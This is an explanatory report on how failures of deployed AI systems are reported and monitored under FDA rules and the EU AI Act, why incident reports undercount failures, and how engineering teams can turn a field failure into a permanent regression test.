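US manufacturers of medical devices, including software that reads scans, must tell the FDA within 30 days about any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, and about any malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Individual doctors may report voluntarily. Manufacturers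 have no general duty to keep measuring a system's accuracy after it goes on sale, although the FDA can impose one for a particular device.

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. The supplier of a high-risk system must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The supplier must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. A breach of fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, so a wrongful arrest after a false face match could qualify even if nobody was hurt.

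These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the starting dates for that class have moved:

| Kind of system | Original date | Date under the EU's "digital omnibus" amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as police face recognition | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's medical device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their devices and to report serious incidents on deadlines similar to the Act's. The Act's monitoring rules mostly don't cover cars, but the EU's separate approval rules for automated vehicles require manufacturers to report on how their vehicles perform in use.

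### Why reports undercount failures

A failure is reported only if someone notices it, connects it to the system, and has a reason to write it down. People often don't notice a missed detection because it looks like a normal result. If a missed tumour turns up a year later, few hospitals will check the software's original output.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system can't properly assess their safety. That system, including its forms, developed around devices that break. A model that performs slightly worse on one hospital's new scanner hasn't broken, and no single patient's case would show the decline.

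Companies also control much of the evidence, and failures become public late. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1305*, which relies on news reports, dates the bias in the UK police face search to December 2025, 15 months after police chiefs learned of it. Counting reports can also make a more careful company look worse, because a company that monitors its system closely will have more failures to report than one that doesn't.

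The number of reports also can't show how often a system fails unless we know how much it was used. Ten missed pedestrians in a million kilometres is a far lower rate than ten in a thousand. Regulators could make reports much more useful by requiring companies to also state how often the system encountered the condition in question.

### Turning a failure into a permanent test

A failure that surfaces in use has already put someone at risk, so the team should make sure it never has to discover it again. For the invented detector, that would mean the following:

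1. Save the original sensor data, the software version and the settings, before the car overwrites them.
2. Run the same recording again and confirm that the detector still fails on it.
3. Describe the kind of situation in words, and check the description on fresh images.
4. Collect variations, with other streets, cameras, clothes and amounts of rain, and label them.
5. Use some of these to repair the detector and keep the rest for testing only.
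6. Run the test on every later version, and block the release if it fails.

The variations matter most, because a car that later drove between cones near San Francisco would have passed a test that replayed only the closed ramps in Phoenix. For a failure like the one with school buses, the team also needs a simulator, because a recording can't show what would happen after the car starts to move. The test should cover the whole decision process, including the remote worker who answers questions the car sends.

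The last step protects against the fault returning. A test with stopped school buses, run on every release, would have had a good chance of catching Waymo's fault before September, even though the change that caused it was in a different part of the software.

Teams should replace some of the test images from time to time, because engineers who use the same ones for years will gradually fit the system to them. They should also report results on these images separately from the general error rate, because images collected from past failures are much harder than those from ordinary driving.
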